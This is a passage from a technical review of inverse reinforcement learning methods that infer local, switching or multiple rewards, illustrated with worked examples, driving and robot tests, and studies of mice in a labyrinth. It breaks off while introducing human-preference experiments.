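The gradient $g$ lists how fast the total reward changes as each action changes. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives and describes how sharply the total reward curves. When we put this expansion into the integral, $e^{r(u)}$ cancels, and completing the square turns the remaining exponent into

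$$-\tfrac12 g^{\top}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12(\tilde u-u+H^{-1}g)^{\top}H(\tilde u-u+H^{-1}g)$$

If the path lies near a peak of the total reward, the second term describes a bell curve in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the length of the list $u$. The integral of this bell curve is $(2\pi)^{d/2}|-H|^{-1/2}$. Taking logarithms gives the approximate log-likelihood:

$$\log P(u)\approx\tfrac12 g^{\top}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$$

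The first term is zero at a peak and negative close to it, so it penalises rewards under which the agent could have done better with small changes. The second term favours rewards that make the peak sharp. A constant reward has no curvature, so the second term goes to minus infinity and rules out this degenerate reward.

A program then looks for the reward function that gives the recorded paths the highest total log-likelihood. If the initial reward is badly chosen, a recorded path may lie in a valley, where the formula is undefined. Levine and Koltun add an artificial reward that turns every valley into a peak, and gradually reduce it to zero during the search.

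### The lower of two peaks

Suppose a woman walks past a pond, passing $u$ metres to the right of its centre. There is a path on each side, at $u=-3$ and $u=3$. She likes the view from the right-hand path, so her total reward is the larger of $-2(u+3)^2$ and $8-2(u-3)^2$. One day she takes the left-hand path, at exactly $u=-3$.

Going left is very surprising if we consider both paths. The integral is about $1.25\times(1+e^8)$, or 3,737, so the density at −3 is about 1/3,737 and its logarithm is about −8.2. A soft-optimal agent with this reward would go left about once in 3,000 walks.

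The local formula gives a very different answer. At −3 the gradient is 0 and the second derivative is −4, so the log-likelihood is

$$\tfrac12\log 4-\tfrac12\log 2\pi=-0.23$$

This corresponds to a density of 0.80, about 3,000 times as high as before. If she had strayed half a metre from the middle of the path, the gradient term would have lowered the log-likelihood by 0.5. The method therefore counts straying from the middle of the path against a reward function, but doesn't count taking the wrong side of the pond.

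That is useful if she didn't know about the other path. A method that covers the whole park would infer from many such walks that she prefers the left, while the local method leaves the question open. But if she goes left because she is afraid of the geese on the right, the local method can't detect this. The value of the right-hand path doesn't appear in the formula, so it could be 8, 0 or −100.

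### Navigation, a robot arm and simulated driving

Levine and Koltun tested this idea most directly in a simple navigation task, in which an agent moves on a plane with an attractive area in the centre and four unattractive ones around it. To produce locally optimal examples, they started with random actions and improved them in small steps until no small change helped. They then measured how much true reward an agent would lose by following the best overall paths under the learned reward from 32 new starting points.

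Both versions of the method, one using a weighted sum of features and the other learning a more flexible function of them, converged to the correct policy. The comparison method, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that the examples are soft-optimal among all possible paths. It didn't reach the correct policy no matter how many locally optimal examples it was given, although some of its error came from dividing the plane into a grid.

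The local method probably recovered a reward that works globally because the examples began in different places and one set of features had to fit them all. The weighted-sum version used 25 bell-shaped bumps at known places, plus a penalty on large actions. Doubling the height of a bump of fixed width also doubles its curvature, so an agent near its top will stay closer to the best path. How carefully the agent moves in one place can therefore reveal how much that place is worth compared with others. In the pond example, both peaks had the same curvature despite their different heights, so the woman's care did not show which was worth more.

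For the robot arm, the reward depended on the position of the arm's end. Increasing the number of joined links from two to eight raised the number of state variables from 4 to 16, but the quality of the learned reward barely declined. Maximum-entropy IRL became impractical beyond two links because its grid grew too large. Only the flexible version could learn the reward when the features gave just the position of the arm's end. The examples in the arm tests were globally optimal, so these results concern speed and flexibility, not tolerance of bad routes.

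The driving test used human examples of three styles in a simulator. An aggressive driver cut in front of other cars, an evasive one drove fast but kept clear of them, and a tailgater followed closely. Levine and Koltun compared drives under the learned rewards with human drives held out of the training data. "Behind" and "in front" give the time spent within two car lengths of another car.

| Style | Driver | Speed (km/h) | Behind (s) | In front (s) |
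|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The three styles are easy to recognise in the learned drives. The match is looser than the researchers suggest, since the learned tailgater drives 15 per cent slower than the human one and the learned evasive driver spends 60 per cent more time behind other cars. Nobody knows the human drivers' true rewards, so we can't tell from this test whether the method recovered them.

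Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method wastes information when an agent has chosen the best route overall. It also needs features that change smoothly, so it handles abrupt boundaries such as a kerb poorly, and it assumes that the outcome of every action is certain. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) extends local matching to noisy systems. It compares optimal and demonstrated paths over a short stretch ahead, then moves on and combines the pieces to learn one cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

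### Learning how many rewards there are

All of these local methods fit a single reward to the examples. If the examples come from people with different goals, the observer also has to decide how many rewards to fit. Choi and Kim's method uses the data to help make this choice. Like the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, it sorts whole journeys into groups, but the observer doesn't have to specify the number of groups.

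The model groups journeys using a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over ways of grouping things. Before taking a journey's actions into account, the model gives it a probability of joining each existing group proportional to the number of journeys already there, and a probability of starting a new group proportional to a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1 and nine other journeys, a new group has a prior probability of 10 per cent. The program repeatedly proposes a different group for each journey, and is more likely to accept the move if the new group's reward predicts the journey's actions well. It also adjusts each group's reward to fit the journeys currently in it.

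One test used a simulated motorway with three lanes. Two drivers liked to go fast and avoid collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third preferred to drive more slowly and hit other cars. The program received three unlabelled drives from each driver. Choi and Kim measured how much a driver would lose, by his own true reward, if he followed the best policy for the learned reward. A reviewer wanted this kind of test from Nguyen and colleagues. The table gives averages over ten sets of drives.

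| Method | Groups found | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for each drive | not applicable | 0.52 |
| EM with at most 3 groups | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM with at most 6 groups | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 3.1 | 0.36 |

EM did worst when it was given the correct number of groups, because it often merged two drivers and had no spare group to separate them. With six groups available, it usually found three. Its average loss was then still higher than the Dirichlet process's, but the standard error was 0.57, so the ten sets don't establish a reliable difference. The Dirichlet process's advantage over separate rewards is smaller but more certain, with a standard error of 0.05 on each average.

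Choi and Kim also recorded three games of Mario Bros in each of four playing styles. Their program clearly misplaced one game, putting a player who liked coins but avoided killing enemies in the expert's group. It also gave one of the enemy killer's games a group of its own. The learned rewards made sense. In the coin collector's group, for example, a coin had a weight of 1 and killing an enemy −0.81. EM sorted the games less well, even with 100 restarts.

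Like the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, this one can't describe a player who collects coins for a minute and then rushes to the finish, unless someone first splits the game into two parts.

### Grouping actions by subgoal

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) applied the same kind of grouping to single actions. In the basic version, each group has a subgoal, which is one state with a positive reward, and every other state has a reward of zero. This can explain a complicated route simply, as a series of places to reach.

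For each recorded action, the program compares the possible subgoals. The weight of an existing subgoal $g_j$ is

$$n_j\,\pi(a_i|s_i,g_j)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of other actions in its group, and $\pi(a_i|s_i,g_j)$ is the probability that a soft-optimal agent heading for $g_j$ would take the recorded action. A new subgoal gets a weight of $\eta$, a constant like $\alpha$ above, times the probability of the action under a subgoal drawn at random. The program assigns the action to a subgoal with probability proportional to these weights, then updates the subgoals and repeats the process.

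Suppose six of the woman's other actions belong to the subgoal "home" and three to "park", and $\eta$ is 1. At the square she takes the park path, which has a probability of 0.9 if she is heading for the park, 0.1 if she is heading home and 0.5 under a random subgoal. The weights are 2.7 for the park, 0.6 for home and 0.5 for a new subgoal, so the program assigns the action to the park with probability 0.71.

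These weights ignore the order of her actions, so they are the same even if all her actions just before and after this one belong to "home". This makes it easier to explain an isolated error as the pursuit of another goal. In the switching model, explaining a single step towards the park in the middle of a walk home this way would require two changes of goal. With the switching probability of 0.2 from the earlier example, that explanation has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036, while a mistake has a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.064. The switching model therefore makes a mistake more probable, whereas Michini and How's model makes a different goal 4.5 times as probable as a mistake.

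Michini and How also assume that the agent reached each of its subgoals somewhere in the records, which limits the search to places the agent visited. The program needs to calculate the best route to each of these places only once, which saves a lot of time when the map is large and the records are short.

The researchers tested the subgoal method on a 20 by 20 grid with some walls. In the most instructive test, the agent started at the bottom of the grid, visited three places in turn and returned to its starting point. The researchers gave the program five demonstrations of this loop and counted how many of the recorded actions each method's learned policy got wrong. Three methods that fit a single reward never settled on a good policy, while the subgoal method found all four subgoals. The single-reward methods could have handled the loop if the state had included a record of the places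 already visited.

In a test where the agent's behaviour came from a single reward built from six features, the subgoal method did about as well as the others, even though the agent had no subgoals. Inferred subgoals can therefore predict an agent's behaviour well without describing what the agent wants.

A simpler test with three subgoals shows another limit. After 100 rounds, the program had found the correct subgoals, but it was still changing which subgoal it assigned to some actions, because those actions led towards more than one. For example, a step north could be towards either of two places in the north. Information about time would help in such cases, since a person heading to one place is usually still heading there a moment later.

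### Adding time and order

Surana and Srivastava (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent's reward change over time without fixing the number of rewards in advance. Their agent switches between simpler patterns of behaviour, each described by its own Markov decision process. They use a "sticky" version of the Dirichlet process, which makes the agent more likely to continue with its current pattern than to change. This prevents the program from explaining every odd action as a brief change of goal. They report good results in a simulated surveillance task. Their method could already learn the number of rewards within a changing recording when Nguyen and colleagues left that problem to future work.

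Many tasks have to be done in a particular order, but neither stickiness nor grouping by subgoal requires the agent to follow one. To park between two cars, for example, a driver first pulls up alongside the front car and then backs in, and doing the first part badly can spoil the second. In *HIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) wanted to help robots learn tasks like this from a few demonstrations.

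Their program divides the demonstrations where the motion changes. It describes each short stretch of movement with a linear rule that predicts the next position from the current one, and marks the moments when a different rule starts to fit better. It then groups the moments that occur at similar places and times in many demonstrations. Each group becomes a subgoal, and the program estimates the number of subgoals from the data.

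Krishnan and colleagues keep the subgoals in order by adding a zero or one to the state for each subgoal, to record whether the agent has reached it. They then use ordinary IRL on this larger set of states. The driver can now have different rewards in the same position before and after pulling up. This is formally a single reward function, but it contains a local reward for each stage of the task.

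An agent that plans with this reward can foresee later stages, unlike the agents in the switching model. For example, when it pulls up, it can choose a position that makes backing in easier. The values at the end of one stage include the rewards available in the next, so the observer doesn't have to guess exit values separately for each stage.

In the parking simulation, a robot that learned from these rewards reached a success rate of 80 per cent in 32 per cent fewer time steps than one that learned from a single reward inferred by maximum-entropy IRL. When the car's velocity was missing from the state, only the robot with the staged rewards reached 80 per cent. Velocity matters because a car can be in the same place whether it is moving forwards or backwards, and the correct action depends on which stage the driver has reached.

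These results show that the staged rewards are useful for teaching a robot. They are weaker evidence of what the demonstrators wanted, because the researchers measured success at the task, not agreement with the demonstrators' goals. Motion and goals can also change separately. A man who walks round a corner changes direction but not destination, while a woman who decides to walk past her house to the shops may continue in a straight line. The program detects changes that many demonstrations share, so it will miss a change of mind that happens only once.

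*SWIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) also divides tasks at points where the motion changes consistently across demonstrations. It learns a sequence of local rewards for robot tasks whose final reward comes only after a long delay.

### Convex optimisation with several subgoals

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) adapts Ng and Russell's original method to behaviour that is "strongly inconsistent with optimality". Ng and Russell's problem is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best overall. The observer therefore doesn't need random restarts, and two laboratories with the same data and settings can obtain the same best score. Zhu and colleagues consider this important for psychology and neuroscience, where researchers may base many later analyses on the inferred reward.

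The original method requires the agent's action to be optimal in every state. If the agent passes through the same cell in different directions on the way to different places, the method may return a reward of zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues divide the record at known times and solve a separate problem for each segment, using only the states the agent visited in that segment. A move to any other state becomes a move that leaves the agent where it is, as if there were a wall. (When a move has several possible outcomes, they remove those outside the segment and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.)

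They tested this with a simulated snake on a grid of 48 by 48 cells. Only one cell held a reward at any time, and when the snake reached it, a reward appeared in another random cell. The snake made 2,022 moves, and the reward changed place 48 times. They told the program when each change happened. In every segment, the cell with the highest inferred reward was the correct one, and the learned policies matched 94 per cent of the snake's actions. The program took 432 milliseconds to process the whole record.

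The result is less impressive than it looks, because each segment ends when the snake reaches the reward. Choosing the last cell of every segment should therefore identify the rewards equally well, without any IRL. The difficult part would have been finding when the snake's goal changed, which Zhu and colleagues leave to other methods.

The walls around a segment also make it easy to fit a reward. Suppose an agent crosses a corridor of three cells and stops in the last, moves always succeed, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. With the settings from the snake test, where rewards lie between −100 and 100 and the penalty weight is 0.5, the method assigns 100 to the last cell and −100 to each of the others. The values of the three cells are then 620, 800 and 1,000, so moving forward is always best. As in the walk home, the negative rewards come from the search for the sharpest separation, so they don't show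 that the agent dislikes the first two cells.

The same would happen if the corridor were a long detour, since the method has removed the shorter route from the map. A detour can look suboptimal only if two parts of it pass next to each other, so that the agent could have taken a shortcut between visited cells. Levine and Koltun's method ignores routes that differ greatly from the recorded one, so it too can explain a badly chosen route even when a very different one would have been better.

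Zhu and colleagues also tested the original single-reward method on a 16-by-16 grid, where the goal did not change and the program saw the agent's whole policy. The learned reward led to the same best action as the true reward in 94 per cent of the states. It still differed noticeably from the true reward, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means that the two differ only in size.

### What each method needs in advance

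The methods differ in what they divide and in how much the observer has to supply.

| Method | What determines the division | What the observer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and Koltun | No division, since one reward covers all paths | Smooth features and the effects of actions |
| Choi and Kim | Similar preferences across whole journeys | Features, separate journeys and a prior on the number of groups |
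| Michini and How | The subgoal of each action, regardless of time | The effects of actions and a prior on the number of subgoals |
| Surana and Srivastava | Changes of behaviour over time | A prior on the number of patterns and on how long they last |
| Krishnan and colleagues (*HIRL*) | Shared changes in motion and progress through the task | Features and several demonstrations of the same task |
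| Zhu and colleagues | Times given in advance | The times of the changes and the effects of actions |

None of these methods starts by dividing the map into regions, the approach the founding question suggests. Michini and How's method comes closest when each place has only one subgoal, because the places that share a subgoal then form a region. However, too many subgoals explain as little as a separate reward for every crossing. In the three-room cycle, for example, the method could make each room the subgoal of the room before it. The prior on the number of subgoals makes such explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

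The choice of method matters most when someone gives up a goal before reaching it. Suppose a woman sets out for the baker, remembers halfway that the shop is closed and goes home. If she never reaches the baker in the records, Michini and How's program can't choose the shop as a subgoal. It can only choose a place she visited, such as the point where she turned round. Zhu and colleagues' method would give the highest reward to the same point if the segment ended there. Levine and Koltun's method would also tend to infer that something there attracted her, because she could have walked less by turning round a few metres earlier.

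Krishnan and colleagues' program would probably ignore the turn unless she made it on many evenings. The switching model could infer that she was heading for the baker, because its rewards apply to the whole map, including places she hasn't reached. But the observer would need to include the shop among the features, and one short walk towards it would be weak evidence that she wanted to go there.

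## Observation of animals: rewards that change with place, time and need

A mouse cannot report whether it changed its goal or took a wrong turn, but an experimenter can control how thirsty it is and where it finds water, then compare the inferred rewards with a need whose cause is known. Most studies that fit several rewards to animals use recordings from one experiment, in which mice spent a night in a maze.

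### Mice in a labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze of tunnels and left the mouse alone for seven hours. The maze branches like a tree, with six levels of junctions and no loops. It has 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. These 127 places, or nodes, are the states in all the models that follow.

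Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to 24 hours. One dead end held a port that gave them a drop of water, then nothing for 90 seconds. Another ten mice had water in their cages and received none in the maze. (One of them barely entered the maze, so the researchers left it out.)

After about ten drinks, the thirsty mice had learned the way to the port, which takes six correct choices among three options each. Late in the night, about three-quarters of their walks from the entrance to the port were perfect. But they still spent 84 per cent of their time in the maze exploring, compared with 95 per cent for the other mice. Rosenberg and colleagues count all time in the maze as exploration unless the mouse is walking directly to the water or the exit. A reward for water alone explains the direct walks, but not why a thirsty mouse keeps visiting dead ends it has already seen many times.

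### Goals that fade in and out

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the mouse's reward as a mixture of a few goal maps. A goal map $u_k$ gives a reward to every node, and its weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ changes with the time $t$ since the mouse entered the maze:

$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s),\qquad \alpha_{k,t}=\alpha_{k,t-1}+\epsilon_{k,t}$$

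The steps $\epsilon_{k,t}$ come from a bell curve centred on zero, and the weights drift slowly when the curve is narrow. At every moment, the modelled mouse is soft-optimal for its current reward and plans as if that reward would last forever.

The weights follow the same schedule on every trip, so the model suits only trips that unfold similarly. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips. Each mouse made over 100 trips, but the researchers kept only 200 in total from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. They fitted the model to 80 per cent of each set and tested it on the rest.

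For the thirsty mice, two maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water port and one with a high reward at home. Water was more attractive at first, but home became more attractive after about six seconds. For the other mice, the model inferred a home map and an "explore" map, which made many nodes rewarding and home very unrewarding. The port had about the same inferred reward as the average node for these mice, as expected, because they never got water there. In both groups, the model predicted the held-out trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

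Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change from water to home to satiation and fatigue, but six seconds is a short time for a mouse to get tired. The change probably reflects the mouse's arrival at the port, since a direct walk there takes six steps and practised mice could do it in two seconds. Once the mouse has drunk, it can get no more water from the port for 90 seconds. Time since entering the maze can stand in for arrival at the port because the selected trips are so similar.

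### Goals that switch

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, used the same 200 and 207 trips but replaced the gradual mixture with abrupt switches. The mouse has one active reward at a time, as the taxi drivers did in Nguyen and colleagues' model. The difference is that the probability of a switch depends only on which reward is active, not on where the mouse is. If $\Pi_i$ is the probability of starting with reward $i$ and $\Lambda_{ij}$ the probability of going from reward $i$ to reward $j$, the probability of the mouse's choices on a trip is

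$$\sum_{z_0,\dots,z_n}\Pi_{z_0}\,\pi_{z_0}(a_0|s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Lambda_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t|s_t)$$

The sum covers every possible sequence of active rewards $z_0,\dots,z_n$, and the program fits the model by expectation-maximisation. Zhu and colleagues chose the number of rewards with a criterion that penalises extra parameters, which gave two for both groups. For the thirsty mice, one reward leads them to the water and the other back to the entrance. For the other mice, one keeps them in the maze and the other takes them home.

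A second reward clearly improved the predictions for the thirsty mice, and the model also predicted held-out trips better than Ashwood and colleagues' model. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that animals' goals change in steps. However, in a simulated grid their method beat the older one even with a single reward, so some of its advantage comes from how it fits rewards rather than from switching. Ashwood and colleagues also used the held-out trips to choose settings such as the number of maps, and Zhu and colleagues used them to pick the best of ten random starts, so both sets of scores are somewhat optimistic.

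Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, used the thirsty mice's long recordings instead of selected trips. They cut the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps and fitted their model to 80 per cent of these. In their model, the probability of a switch, $P(z_{t+1}|z_t,s_t)$, also depends on the current node, and the reward $r_z(s_t,s_{t-1})$ can depend on the previous node. If the reward depends only on the current node, the model is the same as Nguyen and colleagues' switching model. If the switches don't depend on the node either, it is Zhu and colleagues' model. Both additions improved the predictions for held-out stretches.

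Three rewards fitted best, one each for water, home and exploration. While a mouse was exploring, its reward was 1.0 for leaving the water port, 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes sense because the port stays empty for 90 seconds after a drink.

Ke and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the agent received water only once per visit. The models with place-dependent switching reliably identified when the goal changed, but only the version whose reward also depended on the previous position recovered the goals accurately. An observer using Nguyen and colleagues' model could therefore have identified when this agent changed its goal but been wrong about what the goal was.

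### A score that keeps rising

A 2026 study applies a more flexible model to the same 238 stretches. In Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, a small neural network keeps a running summary of the mouse's past and uses it to estimate the probability of each goal at each step. The researchers report these average log-likelihoods per step on held-out data:

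| Number of rewards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the mouse's actual move rises from 42 per cent with one reward to 52 per cent with three. Ke and colleagues' model scored −0.73 with three rewards.

Sheng and colleagues chose three rewards, which again correspond to water, home and exploration. They argue that the gains level off from the fourth reward, but the table shows that the gains only get smaller. They also acknowledge that too many rewards break a recording into pieces that nobody can name. The likelihood alone therefore doesn't show how many goals a mouse has.

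The comparison with Ke and colleagues may also be unfair. At each step, the input to Sheng and colleagues' network includes the mouse's current action. If the published score uses the network's output directly, as the formulas suggest, the input already contains the action the network is supposed to predict.

Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has two rewards, one that gives left a probability of 0.9 and one that gives right a probability of 0.9. A network that takes the turn as input can select the matching reward every time. The model then gives each turn a probability of 0.9, although the chance beforehand was only 0.5. Sheng and colleagues penalise rapid changes of goal, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

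They also tested their model on a simulated agent that was more likely to give up the more barriers it had met. The model with two rewards had the highest likelihood, but its error in estimating the values under the agent's main goal was slightly higher than that of a method with one reward (2.40 against 2.06). Its error for the goal of giving up was lower (5.60 against 6.74).

### Does a better fit show that goals change?

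In the models of Zhu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues, the reward can depend on the action as well as the node. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that one such reward is enough to match how often the mice take each turning at each node. So if a second reward improves the model, the mouse's choices depend on something besides its current node. That could be a goal or anything else about the mouse's recent past.

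Suppose a mouse with no goal walks along a straight tunnel and turns round only when it reaches an end. It goes left on half its visits to any node between the ends, so the best model with one reward gives each move there a probability of 0.5. A model with a reward at each end can predict nearly every move if it switches rewards whenever the mouse reaches an end. An observer will conclude that the mouse alternates between two goals, although it only has a habit of not turning back partway.

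Rosenberg and colleagues found that a real mouse's choice at a junction depends strongly on which way it came in. Mice tend to move on instead of going back, and to alternate left and right turns. They have a weaker tendency to leave a straight passage for a side branch.

The researchers simulated a walker that had only these tendencies, described by four numbers for each mouse. It explored about 87 per cent as efficiently as a real mouse, compared with 60 per cent for a walker that turned at random. The mice without water in the maze visited the outer dead ends 2.2 times as often as the inner ones. The simulated walker's ratio was 1.97, even though no place was worth more to it than any other. An observer who fitted a reward to its movements would probably infer that it liked the edge of the maze.

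Ke and colleagues' use of the previous node doesn't solve this problem. Every move in the maze succeeds, so the value of each option at a junction is

$$r(s_t,s_{t-1})+\gamma V(s_{t+1},s_t)$$

The first term is the same for every option, so it cancels when the mouse compares them. The second term doesn't depend on where the mouse came from. The modelled mouse therefore makes the same choices whichever way it entered the junction, as long as its goal stays the same. The model can represent the habit of moving on only through a change of goal.

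The evidence for a water goal is much better, and it doesn't depend on IRL. Rosenberg and colleagues counted how often mice walked directly to the port from distant parts of the maze, and compared this with direct walks to three other dead ends in equivalent positions. For one mouse, the two rates were the same until about 35 minutes in, when direct walks to the port suddenly became five times as frequent. Turning habits can't explain this, because they would lead the mouse to the other dead ends just as often.

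The exploration goal needs a comparison with a model that has no rewards. Rosenberg and colleagues built one that predicts the next turn from the last few nodes. During exploration, it reduced the uncertainty about a choice at a junction from 1.59 bits, the value for a blind guess among three options, to 1.24. The later teams mostly compared their maze models with other models that infer rewards. Their scores aren't comparable with Rosenberg and colleagues' figure, which leaves out easy moves such as turning back at a dead end. Scoring both kinds of model on the same moves would show whether the inferred goals predict anything that habits don't.

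*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) first learns recurring patterns of behaviour, then calculates a changing reward from them by subtracting the discounted value of what follows. The predictions come from the patterns, so their accuracy can't confirm that the calculated rewards drive the animal.

Another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments shows how a change of strategy can look like a change of goal. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct side changed once a mouse was doing well. The researchers selected a model with three "intentions". Under the first, the mouse stayed after a drink and switched after a miss, and it chose correctly 86 per cent of the time. Under the second, it stayed after a drink but chose at random after a miss, and was right 64 per cent of the time. Under the third, it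 switched sides whatever had happened, and was right 56 per cent of the time. The mouse may well have wanted water throughout, but sometimes pursued it carelessly or tried the other side to check whether the water had moved. The model gives each strategy its own reward because it can represent a change in behaviour only as a change in reward.

### Changing the need, the animal or the brain

An experimenter who controls the animal's need can test an inferred reward more directly. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how the worm *C. elegans* navigates by temperature. They first kept the worms at a constant temperature. Well-fed worms usually seek the temperature they were raised at, while starved worms avoid it. According to Ke and colleagues, the inferred rewards revealed different strategies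 in fed and unfed worms. The experimenters know what caused this difference. But the method assumes a fixed reward, as Ashwood and colleagues point out, so the study doesn't test whether goals change within a recording.

Ashwood and colleagues also note that the worm study used a linearly solvable model. In this kind of model, the animal has a default way of moving, and rewards explain only its departures from that default. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) gives the probability of moving from place $i$ to place $j$ as

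$$p_{ij}=\bar p_{ij}\,e^{u_j}$$

where $\bar p_{ij}$ is the default probability and $u_j$ measures how far the animal departs from it. Such a model could separate habits from goals in the labyrinth. The turning habits were nearly the same in both groups of mice. An observer could therefore measure them in the mice that had no need of water and use them as the default for the thirsty ones, as long as the state included the direction of travel. The rewards would then have to explain only what thirst adds.

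The two groups of mice in the labyrinth are a less clean test of need than the worms, because they differ both in thirst and in whether the port gave water. We can't tell which difference made the port rewarding. Testing thirsty mice with a dry port would help to separate the two. To find out whether goals change during a trip, an experimenter would have to change the need during the recording, for example by making the port give a large drink on some randomly chosen visits. If the inferred water reward reflects thirst, it should fall further after a large drink than after a small one, even though the port stays empty for 90 seconds in both cases.

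The 238 stretches came from only ten mice, about 24 from each, so a random split puts the same mice in both the fitting and the test data. If whole mice were held out instead, good predictions would show that the inferred rewards are not peculiar to one animal. They still wouldn't distinguish goals from habits, because the turning habits varied by only about 3 per cent between mice and would carry over to a new mouse just as well.

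Ashwood and colleagues suggest comparing the inferred rewards with recordings of brain activity. A simple correlation would be weak evidence, because the inferred goal and much of the mouse's brain activity both depend on where the mouse is. The evidence would be more convincing if the mouse reached the same junction twice from the same direction, the model inferred a different goal each time, and activity related to thirst also differed.

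Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, studied mutant mice that lack both of these brain structures. The mice could still learn a complex route within hours. Their main deficit was inefficient exploration, which delayed their learning. The researchers didn't infer rewards, but such mice would be a good test for a method that does. If the mutation leaves thirst unchanged, the method should find the same desire for water as in ordinary mice and attribute the difference in behaviour to how the mutants search.

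### Putting thirst and memory into the state

An observer can turn any of these switching models into a model with one reward by adding the active goal $z$ to the state:

$$R\big((s,z),a\big)=r_z(s,a)$$

This only renames the problem unless the observer can replace $z$ with something measurable. In the labyrinth, we know when each mouse drank, so the time since its last drink could stand in for thirst. Dividing that time into ten intervals would give 127 × 10 = 1,270 states, far fewer than the 16,129 possible pairs of current and previous nodes. A single fixed reward function, in which the reward for drinking grows with the time since the last drink, might then explain both why mice go to the port and why they leave it.

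However, time since the last drink reflects both the mouse's thirst and the port's condition, since just after a drink the mouse is less thirsty and the port is empty. The mouse may not know exactly when the port will work again, and Rosenberg and colleagues report that many visits came too early. These visits would look like mistakes if the state included the port's true condition. The state should instead include what the mouse believes about the port, which the observer has to estimate.

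Adding memory to the state soon makes the number of states too large. In the experiment with two spouts, Zhu and colleagues' state included the choice and outcome of each of the last three trials, which gives $4^3=64$ states. Even with this much memory, models with several rewards predicted held-out trials better than a model with one. With more than three trials in the state, the single-reward model began to overfit. Each extra trial multiplies the number of states by four, and the mice made only about 5,600 choices in total. A hidden goal summarises a longer past with far fewer numbers. Switching models may therefore predict well because they represent memory compactly, whether or not the animal has several goals.

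Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer a single reward together with the memory it depends on. They represent the reward as a reward machine, which can give different rewards in the same place depending on what has happened before. For a thirsty mouse, a machine with two states, "has just drunk" and "ready to drink again", might be enough.

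Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the mice's search doesn't require a memory of all the places they have visited and that local turning rules largely explain it. A single reward that depends on thirst, combined with those rules, might therefore explain the recordings about as well as three rewards that switch. Exploration would need much more memory if mice were looking for places they hadn't visited recently, since even a simple record of which of the 64 dead ends a mouse has visited has $2^{64}$ possible values.

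The two accounts imply different degrees of foresight. A mouse with a single reward for drinking and a rough sense of time would expect the port to refill, so it would tend to stay nearby as the 90 seconds ran out. With a discount factor of 0.97 per step, a drink worth 10 is worth 9.4 from two steps away but only 6.9 from twelve steps away, the greatest distance in the maze. In the switching models, an exploring mouse plans as if it would explore forever, so the approaching refill gives it no reason to stay close. Rosenberg and colleagues have published their recordings, so researchers can check whether thirsty mice drift back towards the port before they set off for another drink.

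## Experiments with people: changed goals or flawed pursuit of one goal

People, unlike mice, can say what they were trying to do, and an experimenter can pay them to pursue a known goal. This makes it easier to test the main alternative to local rewards, which is that a person has one stable reward function but plans with systematic flaws. Researchers who take this view mostly want machines to help people despite their mistakes, so they need to know which actions were mistakes.

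### A walk past the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical doughnut shops. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, but it passes the second doughnut shop, and she eats there instead. This looks like a mistake whether she wanted doughnuts or the café, because the first doughnut shop was closer to where she started and she didn't go on to the café. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second doughnut shop.

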